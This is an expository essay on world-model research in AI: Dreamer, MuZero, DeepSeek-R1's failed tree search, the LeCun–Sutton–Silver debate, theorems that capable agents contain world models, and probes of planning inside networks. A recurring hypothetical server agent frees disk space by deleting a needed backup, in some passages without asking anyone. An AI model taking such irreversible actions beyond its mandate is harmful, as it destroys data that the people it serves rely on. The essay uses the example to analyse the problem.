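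Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applies this idea to large neural networks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model keeps a latent state made up of a memory of the past and a random part that represents the current observation. The training loss has three terms:

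loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is the negative log probability the model assigns to the actual observation, the reward and whether the episode continued. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computed after the observation arrived. L_dyn trains the model to predict the encoder's state, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. L_rep has a low weight, and both terms stop having any effect once the gap is small, so that the encoder does not discard information. The latent state must also retain the observation's contents because the model has to reconstruct the observation from it.

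DreamerV3 then starts from real situations and generates imagined rollouts of 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each state, so that rewards beyond the sixteenth step still count. The target combines the two:

R_t = r_t + γ × [(1 − λ) × v_t + λ × R_{t+1}]

where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how much weight goes to the rollout. The policy learns by REINFORCE, the same method that underlies reward training for language models. The attempts take place inside the world model, though, so they don't use up any real ones. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment it does not look ahead at all. It encodes the observation and samples an action from the policy.

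DreamerV3 outperformed PPO in all eight domains tested, which contained more than 150 tasks, using the same settings throughout. In DMLab, a set of three-dimensional environments, it scored higher than two model-free agents after a tenth as much experience. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. To reach a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or nine days of training on a single GPU. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, had needed human recordings and nine days of training on 720 GPUs.

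Those numbers somewhat exaggerate the gap, because VPT used a mouse and keyboard, whereas DreamerV3 had a simpler set of actions in which a single command crafted an item. The comparison with PPO is better evidence for world models, since both agents had the same tasks and actions. In a test on 14 tasks, DreamerV3 performed worse when the researchers stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping its latent states than when they stopped the reward and value losses from doing so.

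An agent may also get this benefit without reconstructing the observation. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which develops a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, reports that another, MuDreamer, matched Dreamer on Atari games and simulated control tasks. MuDreamer did better than Dreamer when the images had naturalistic backgrounds, whose details are irrelevant to the task.

Newer world-model agents beat DreamerV3 on many Atari games, but not all. In *From Observations to Events* (2026), an agent called EASimulus scored 236.5 in Breakout, compared with 26.9 for DreamerV3 and 30.5 for a human player. DreamerV3 did better in Bank Heist, scoring 1,018.9 to EASimulus's 524.9.

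DreamerV3 had to play Minecraft in order to learn it. That would be a problem for a robot or a server, where a half-trained agent can do real damage. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed this requirement. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

1. The researchers trained a network to compress video frames into latent states and a second network to predict the next ones. The predictor receives latent states mixed with random noise, along with the actions, and its loss is essentially the squared error in recovering the clean states. It needs only four passes per frame, so the whole model runs at 21 frames per second on one GPU.
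2. They added outputs for actions and rewards, and trained these to match the recordings. The prediction of the next frame cannot depend on which task the agent has, only on its actions.
3. They froze the world model and improved the policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for moving far from the human-like policy of the second phase.

The restriction in the second phase matters for both planning and training. If a server agent's world model were given the task "free space safely", it might predict that any action the agent took would be safe.

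The researchers then ran Dreamer 4 for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, the last major step before a diamond, in 29% of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about one in 140. A policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. The version of VPT that had not practiced in the game rarely got past making sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning only from recordings, but it followed a list of intermediate tasks that the researchers had written.

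Two further comparisons show that the world model helped in two ways. A policy that imitated the recordings did better when it started from the world model's network than from Gemma 3, so the network had already learned something useful for acting by predicting video. Training on imagined rollouts then improved the success rate, most of all for the hardest items. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) cites a similar result for FastWAM, a robot system whose policy improved with training on future prediction even though the developers removed the prediction step before deployment.

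The recordings also needed few action labels. Given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% to 100% of the benefit of having all of them, depending on the measure of image quality. This is useful because the internet holds a great deal of video, but very little of it records which buttons the person pressed. However, the model remembers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason.

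Changing the objective takes more work with Dreamer than with a planner. Dreamer 4's policy can switch between the 20 tasks it trained on, but for any other task, the developers need a new reward predictor and another round of training inside the world model. They can reuse the world model itself, and the agent doesn't have to try anything in the real environment.

### Searching and learning together

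MuZero plans before each move and uses its plans to train a policy. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward from a latent state and a possible action. The third predicts a policy and a value from a latent state.

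The planner applies these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts at the present state and moves down the tree. At every state it picks the action with the highest value of, roughly,

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found after that action, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c is a constant. The second part is large for promising actions that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling on one action too early. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the model predicts the next latent state and its value, and the planner updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the agent picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried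 it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

The training loss covers the present state and five imagined steps after it:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The training targets are the actual reward, the return that followed, and the share of search visits each action received. The policy therefore learns to produce immediately what the search found after hundreds of simulations, and the improved policy then guides the next search to better actions.

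This loss does not require the latent state to describe the board or the screen, so the state may lack information that a new objective needs. If the server agent were a MuZero agent trained only to free space, its latent state might not record whether the backup exists. Changing the objective from "free space" to "free space and keep the backup" would then require retraining the model itself.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded the strength of AlphaZero, its predecessor, whose programmers had supplied the rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with model-free agents. A score of 100% is that of a human tester:

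| Agent | Method | Frames of experience per game | Median score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2 | Model-free | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Model-based | 20.0 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | Model-free | 200 million | 431% | Not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Model-based | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

A world model seems to help most when real experience is scarce. On Atari, MuZero's median score was only 6% higher than that of R2D2, a model-free agent, when both had billions of frames. With 200 million frames, MuZero's data-efficient version had a median score 70% higher than that of LASER, which is also model-free. That version searches old games again with the latest network, which produces better training targets without any new play. DreamerV3 later outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation.

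These agents differ in many ways besides the world model, so the researchers also ran a closer comparison on one game, Ms. Pac-Man. They kept MuZero's network but replaced its training objective with model-free Q-learning and removed the search. This agent scored the same as R2D2, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score. This is good evidence that learning a model and searching it helped, although it comes from only one game and doesn't show how much each contributed.

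Searching longer before each move helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it kept improving when given up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it played as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one, which amounts to following the policy. The researchers suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate, and that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what the search could add.

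### Why tree search did not carry over to text

Tree search looks easy to apply to language models because it needs no world model. Each token is a move, and the rules are known exactly, since the next state is the old text plus that token. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer much as it can check who won a game.

DeepSeek tried this early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it failed. The researchers prompted the model to tag the steps of its reasoning so that the search could branch at each one. A value model trained in advance guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek wanted to repeat the cycle that had worked for AlphaZero, in which search improves the model and the improved model improves the search.

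One obstacle to searching over a language model's text was the number of possible continuations. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so there are about 43,000 sequences of three moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. Most are nonsense the model would never write, but a reasoning step can contain dozens of tokens and be phrased in many sensible ways. Even a search that branches only between reasoning steps can cover just a small fraction of the possible continuations.

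The value model was the other obstacle, because it guides every step of the search and its mistakes directly affect the generated text. Judging a half-finished proof is difficult, since an unpromising line may need only one more idea to work. DeepSeek had a related problem with process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, and the benefit was small compared with the extra computation during large-scale training.

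*DeepSeek-R1* reports that tree search can improve answers at the time of use if a pretrained value model guides it. The researchers failed only to keep improving the model by training it on its own searches. R1's published training method relied on scoring complete attempts instead. The failure suggests that even a perfect predictor of the next state is of limited use without a good way to judge that state. It isn't evidence against learned world models, because the search didn't use one.

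Researchers have continued to look for ways around these obstacles. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to overcome a bottleneck in that training. The combination could plausibly help because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, and a search that concentrates on promising partial solutions might find a rare success to learn from.

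An agent can also search over units larger than tokens. Zholus and colleagues cite τ₀-VLA, a 2026 robot system that proposes several subtasks and uses a world model to score them before it acts. A software agent could similarly compare whole commands, of which only a few are usually worth considering. But the result of a command, unlike the result of adding a token, depends on the server. The agent would need either a copy of the server to try each command on or a language world model to predict the server's response.

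## The argument that prediction teaches more than reward

On Atari, MuZero's lead over model-free agents was largest when game experience was scarce. Some prominent researchers expect learning from the world to matter far more than that result suggests, and expect today's language models to run into a limit. The case for world models has four premises:

1. An observation carries more information than a reward.
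2. Practice in a model is cheaper and safer than practice in the world.
3. A model can serve many goals, while a policy serves the goals of its training.
4. Text does not teach physical cause and effect.

### Who makes the argument

Yann LeCun gives prediction the largest role. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which reportedly raised $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He considers language models useful, but in a 2025 interview quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". In the alternative he presents in his slides (LeCun, 2022, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*), one module of the agent estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost.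 He points to infants, who learn a great deal about objects and gravity by watching, before they can do much.

Richard Sutton, the inventor of Dyna, wants agents that never stop learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an agent needs a policy, a value function, a representation of its current situation and a transition model, which predicts what its actions will do. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small part of that.

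David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, gives reward a larger role. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from their own interactions, and that rewards should come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a resting heart rate, rather than from an expert's opinion of an answer. They present a world model as one possible way to connect an agent's reasoning to reality. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reinforcement learning.

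LeCun wants agents to depend less on reward, while Silver wants them to get much more reward from the world. Both think agents must learn directly from the world and that human writing is not an adequate substitute.

### How much an observation teaches

In his slides, LeCun estimates how much information one training example provides. A reward provides a few bits, and only for some examples. A label from a person provides between 10 and 10,000 bits, and predicting future video frames provides millions.

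A similar count works for text. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the result provides

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

which is never more than 1. An observation provides −log₂ P(observation | history, action) bits, which is the world model's own prediction loss in base 2.

| Signal | Information |
| --- | --- |
| Pass or fail, success rate 50% | 1 bit |
| Pass or fail, success rate 80% | 0.72 bits |
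| Pass or fail, success rate 0.1% | 0.011 bits |
| 500 tokens, with an assumed average of 1 bit each | 500 bits |
| 500 tokens, with all 100,000 possible tokens equally likely | about 8,300 bits |

The last row is an upper limit, since real command output is much more predictable than random tokens. But even at 1 bit per token, the observation carries at least 500 times as much information as the result.

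Much of this information may be useless for acting. Suppose the server's output includes a timestamp accurate to a millionth of a second. Its last six digits carry about 20 bits of noise, while the presence of the backup folder carries at most 1 bit. The agent needs only 1 bit to choose between two commands. A reward can also show how much people would mind losing the backup, which the output doesn't. Sutton himself calls reward a "small, crucial part" of what the transition model has to include.

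However, the useful information adds up over an attempt. If only 5 bits of each observation mattered, 50 commands would provide 250 useful bits, compared with at most 1 bit from the final result. Each observation also follows a particular command, whereas a final failure doesn't show which of the 50 commands caused it. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards give GRPO no training signal, but the outputs still show what each command did.

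LeCun proposes handling the noise by predicting latent states, so that the encoder can drop irrelevant details. This is sensible, but it gives up most of the millions of bits that made his comparison striking. It also means that the encoder determines which details are irrelevant before anyone knows the agent's goals.

Developers can make rewards more informative too. Twenty independent tests provide up to 20 bits, and a value function gives feedback before the end of an attempt. In Sutton's example, capturing a chess piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. Observations still contain more to learn from, but a ratio of 500 to 1 in information doesn't necessarily speed up learning how to act by a factor of 500.

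### Pretraining is already prediction

The count above leaves out pretraining, which is most of a language model's training and consists entirely of prediction. LeCun's slides compare learning to a cake, in which prediction is the sponge, learning from human labels is the icing and reward is the cherry. Language models are largely trained this way, so for an argument for prediction over reward to count against them, the critics also need to show that language models predict the wrong things.

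Patel raised this objection with Sutton, asking whether next-token prediction already involves making a prediction and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

A network pretrained on logs of shell sessions learns to predict the server's replies as well as the commands, so it learns a world model along with a policy.

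Part of Sutton's objection still holds, because other people issued the commands in the log, and the log may not contain their reasons. Suppose administrators delete a backup only after asking their colleagues in person. The logs might then show trouble after 1% of deletions, while an agent that deletes without asking would cause trouble 30% of the time. More logs of the same kind would not correct this underestimate. The agent would need data from deletions that nobody had checked first.

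Sutton also objects that a language model does not change when its predictions fail. Patel answered that models do adapt within their context, for example by dropping a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and starting again. That adaptation is real, but it disappears with the context because the weights stay the same. Standard reward training does little to fix this because it leaves the environment's text out of the loss. A language model therefore gets nearly all its training in prediction from other people's actions rather than its own. Developers could add a loss for predicting the results of the model's own commands without abandoning language models.

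### Practice in a model

A robot that practises in the real world can break things, and it can't practise faster than real time. In a review of LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Hongzheng Wang gives the expense and danger of real interaction as a reason for machines to learn largely by observation.

For software agents, the real environment is often easier and faster to use than a model of it. Engineers can copy the server, let the agent delete anything, and then restore the copy. A disk-usage command usually finishes in well under a second. A language world model that writes 100 tokens a second would take five seconds to predict 500 tokens of output, and the prediction might be wrong.

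One of Silver and Sutton's own examples supports this objection. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system was software with known rules, so AlphaProof didn't need to learn a model of it.

The reply is that engineers can copy the server but not the people who use it. The copy will show that deleting the folder frees space, but not whether somebody will ask for the backup next month. Sutton makes a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab. He said that he cared what his interviewers were thinking and that he could not learn this from any synthetic data. He and Javed call the general idea the big world hypothesis. It holds that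 the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, if only because it contains many other agents, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs continual correction.

One interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers have to build such a simulator and repair it whenever it fails to match real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience, so it can correct errors itself.

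A learned simulator needs real data too. To predict whether people will miss a deleted backup, it has to learn from cases in which people did, and these are as slow and expensive to collect as before. The benefit comes afterwards, when the agent can reuse each case in many imagined rollouts. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and note that a new drug would still need real trials even if AI had helped to design it. The premise is therefore strongest for robots and for agents whose work depends on people's reactions, and weakest for programming and formal mathematics, where reward training has made its largest gains.

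### One model for many goals

Suppose a world model predicts three facts about the server: whether there is enough space, whether the backup exists and whether the website is still running. These facts can combine in eight ways. A pass/fail goal specifies which of the eight are acceptable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible goals. If the model gives the probability of each combination after a command, it can be used to score that command for all 256 goals. A policy trained by reward on one goal is not guaranteed to work for the others. LeCun's design relies on this kind of reuse. It has a single world model, which a module called the configurator adapts to each task.

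The objection is that language models already accept new goals in ordinary words, including many that nobody rewarded in training. Having a world model also doesn't make an agent general. The philosopher Toby Ord observed that MuZero needed separate training for each game, and Patel raised this with Sutton. Sutton replied that MuZero's developers had never aimed for one agent across all the games, and that a general agent would treat chess and Atari as different situations in one world. His reply defends the principle but gives no evidence that such an agent would work.

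Sutton also doubts that language models generalise reliably. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on the training data. Where several solutions fit that data, he argues, nothing in the procedure favours one that will also work elsewhere. But developers train world models by gradient descent too, so the same doubt applies to them. Sutton seems to accept this, since he says that no current methods are good at generalising from one state to another. A planner can calculate a score for any of the 256 goals, but the score's accuracy depends on how well the planner predicts the result of a command it may never have tried.

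Someone also has to express the goal in a form that the planner can score. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to convert a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's later feedback would correct the formula. A language model seems well suited for this. Silver and Sutton add that an agent could also use a language model's computations during planning, to choose actions or simulate their consequences. The two approaches therefore seem complementary when an agent has to serve many goals.

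### What text leaves out

LeCun argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. The child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. Assuming the eyes deliver a million bytes a second, that is about 58 trillion bytes. But the amount of raw data is a poor measure of its value, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text contains what people thought worth writing down.

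The stronger argument is about the kind of information. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert points out that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug. Picking one up depends on the mug's shape, the hand's motion and the forces where they touch, which people rarely write down in useful detail.

Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, told a conference in July 2026 that language models learn about the world second-hand. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁* published her talk in Chinese, including these comparisons between people and general-purpose AI models:

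| Benchmark | What it tests | People | Best general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepPhy | Physical reasoning and control | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| IntPhys 2 | Whether events in a synthetic scene are physically possible | Nearly perfect | 55.6% |
| PhysBench | Properties, relations and motion of objects | 95.9% | Below 52% |
| PAI-Bench | Physical common sense about videos | 93.2% | About 65% |
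| WorldPrediction | Predicting and ordering the steps of a task | Nearly perfect | 50% |

Some of these scores come from old models, such as GPT-4o, so they don't show how large the gap is today. Many of the models had trained on images as well as text, so training only on text can't explain their failures. On IntPhys 2, a JEPA model did better than the general-purpose models but worse than people.

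Those who doubt the premise can point to what language models can now do, including new mathematics and long software tasks. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a proof follows from known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the success in software. An unfamiliar program's behavior is also a fact about the world, although documentation and error messages describe much of it in text.

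The evidence from robots and games is mixed. The text-instructed policy π₀.₅ beat the *RoboJEPA* planner at pick-and-place but not at lifting. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4's world model was a better starting point for imitation than Gemma 3. *V-JEPA 2* learned mainly from internet video and needed only a little robot data, which supports LeCun's claim that watching teaches a great deal. But it also suggests that a system can learn passively from existing records first and add a modest amount of its own experience later, which is roughly what defenders of language models propose.

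### Whether to start from a language model

Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that human data is "a kind of fossil fuel" that provides a shortcut but will run out, whereas systems that learn for themselves can keep learning. He and Sutton also argue that human data passes on human mistakes. For example, an agent that learned to reason from texts written a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and only experiments could have corrected it.

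Patel accepted the comparison with fossil fuel but drew a different conclusion. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that burning a non-renewable fuel had not led civilisation to a dead end. Imitation makes a model competent enough to succeed some of the time, and it can then learn from those successes. He expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first and then to build successors that work much as Sutton proposes.

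Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, also think language models can achieve a lot, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists four pathways to superintelligence. One is scaling models and data, and another is a change of technological paradigm.

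Sutton based his reply to Patel on the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that improve with more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. He said researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then switch to experience, but in practice they become attached to the knowledge and others overtake them.

Silver and Sutton wrote that imitation alone was unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that learning from experience would produce it. Reward training probably contributed to the recent mathematics results, which fits their prediction. But the systems that achieved them started as language models, so human text has not yet proved to be the trap that Sutton describes.

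By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton called language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed said he had no objection to any amount of pretraining, and that the dispute was over developers stopping a model's learning once people start using it.

Continuing to train a network is difficult because an update on a single new example can damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move, and regularly adding new units with random weights, so that the network can form new concepts. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. If he is right, they would have to train a new model,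 which Oak Lab has not yet done.

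## Whether capable agents already contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions a capable agent already has a world model, however it was trained. If the agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The debate so far has instead treated a world model as something that developers must add. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This opposes Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it.

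### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A real server fits these conditions poorly because its users change their habits, the agent can't see their plans, and deleting the only copy of a backup can't be undone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, which are often the ones that matter most. This explanation of the proof therefore assumes that the server agent only clears caches and that the disk fills up again after each success.

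The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which must come true now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

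### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that clearing the cache works, which is 0.8. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal that involves clearing the cache ten times. If the agent starts with command A, at most k of the ten attempts must succeed, and if it starts with command B, more than k must succeed. The agent can't affect how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the more likely outcome, and its first command shows which one it picked.

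| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | B |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | B |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | A |

The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k until the agent switches from B to A. The agent switches at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10 = 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point. If it chose A at k = 7, it would succeed at most 32% of the time, but the competence condition requires at least 61%.

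Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for running the command and one for its result, and the first command adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. If the agent is competent up to depth n, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/9) ≈ 0.24 at depth 11 and √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that does a tenth as well as the best policy (δ = 0.9) still has a bound of 0.07 if it maintains that performance up to depth 1,001. So even agents that usually fail need accurate knowledge for long goals.

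The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without distinguishing an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts from one that never happens.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.031 with goals up to depth 200. The procedure worked well on average even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's competence condition. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but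 it doesn't test whether the same is possible with a model-free agent.

### Short-sighted agents

A second theorem covers agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is. If the goal is to free space at once, deleting the backup folder is the better choice whether clearing the cache works 80% or 30% of the time. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

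A short-sighted agent may have a world model, but its competence doesn't prove that it does. Competence at one long task isn't enough either, because an observer needs the agent's choices for several goals to recover all the transition probabilities. This matters for reward training, which can make a policy very good at a long task without making it good at the either-or goals in the proof.

### Random choices and hidden states

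The assumption of a deterministic policy doesn't fit language models, which usually sample their tokens at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies, provided that δ is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, an agent could choose between A and B by coin toss and succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The new bound is looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101.

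Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The observer can ask it to aim for several successes in a row or for a single failure. When clearing the cache works with probability 0.8, the probability of seven successes in a row is 0.21, of one failure 0.20, and of eight successes in a row 0.17. An optimal agent therefore chooses seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes. From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of clearing the cache is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

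Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and try the action there, so it can achieve the goal without noticing. It needs to know the probability only for its first choice, between A and B. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if the agent had limited time. Those conditions are closer to real work, so this extension adds little to the case that real agents have world models.

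*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats prediction as a series of bets between two outcomes. It proves that an agent must have a world model if its average regret (its shortfall from the best possible performance) is low. If the agent can't see the whole state, it also needs a memory that works like beliefs about what it can't see.

### Containing a model and using it

An explicit world model is a separate component that developers can query about any action, while an implicit one is information contained in a network's weights. The theorem establishes only the implicit kind. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent uses the information to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions, although looking up an entry involves no prediction. The observer, not the agent, would combine the entries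 into probabilities.

An agent that plans with an explicit world model needs only a new scoring rule to pursue a new goal. If the model is implicit, developers first have to extract it and then build a planner around it. Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models to aid oversight, but their procedure queries one transition at a time, and real environments have far too many states for that.

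It is also unclear whether language models are competent enough for the theorem to apply. METR's time horizons, for example, don't guarantee a minimum success rate on every goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always reached its goal in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. When it had a choice between two paths, it picked up the useless key 67.3% of the time. These detours wouldn't count against it under the theorem, because "eventually" sets no deadline. But they suggest that factors other than the goal influence its choices, which would make probabilities inferred from those choices less reliable.

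The theorem is more relevant when its competence condition is weaker. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes competence only on average over a set of tasks, and derives a partial world model covering those tasks. This seems the most plausible conclusion for language models, which may have good models of the situations their work involves and poor models of others. The theorems can't show which situations a network models well, so researchers have to examine actual networks.

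### Planning inside a model-free agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a wrong push can make it unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. The network runs its internal computation three times before each move. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

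They looked for plans using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan. In several examples, the plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

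The researchers then changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, and added activation patterns that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. When they added the patterns to the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the plans caused the agent's moves.

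The network's design probably helped, because its activations form a grid that matches the board and its repeated computation suits a gradual search. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The probes decoded only what the agent expected to do and where the boxes would go as a result. An explicit world model could also predict the result of a push that the agent would never consider.

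### Maps inside networks trained on taxi routes

Good performance can also come without a good model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes computed with randomly varied street lengths, and others from random walks.

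Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns with 1,000 rows each, a random choice of column is legal in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore also tested whether a network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A perfect map would score 1 on this test, which they call compression. They also forced the networks to take detours.

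Vafa and colleagues used 6,400 trips from the random-walk network to reconstruct the map that its directions implied. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found a good map after all. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used this map. When they replaced its representation of its current intersection with that of another intersection near the destination, its next move was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with none when they left the representation alone.

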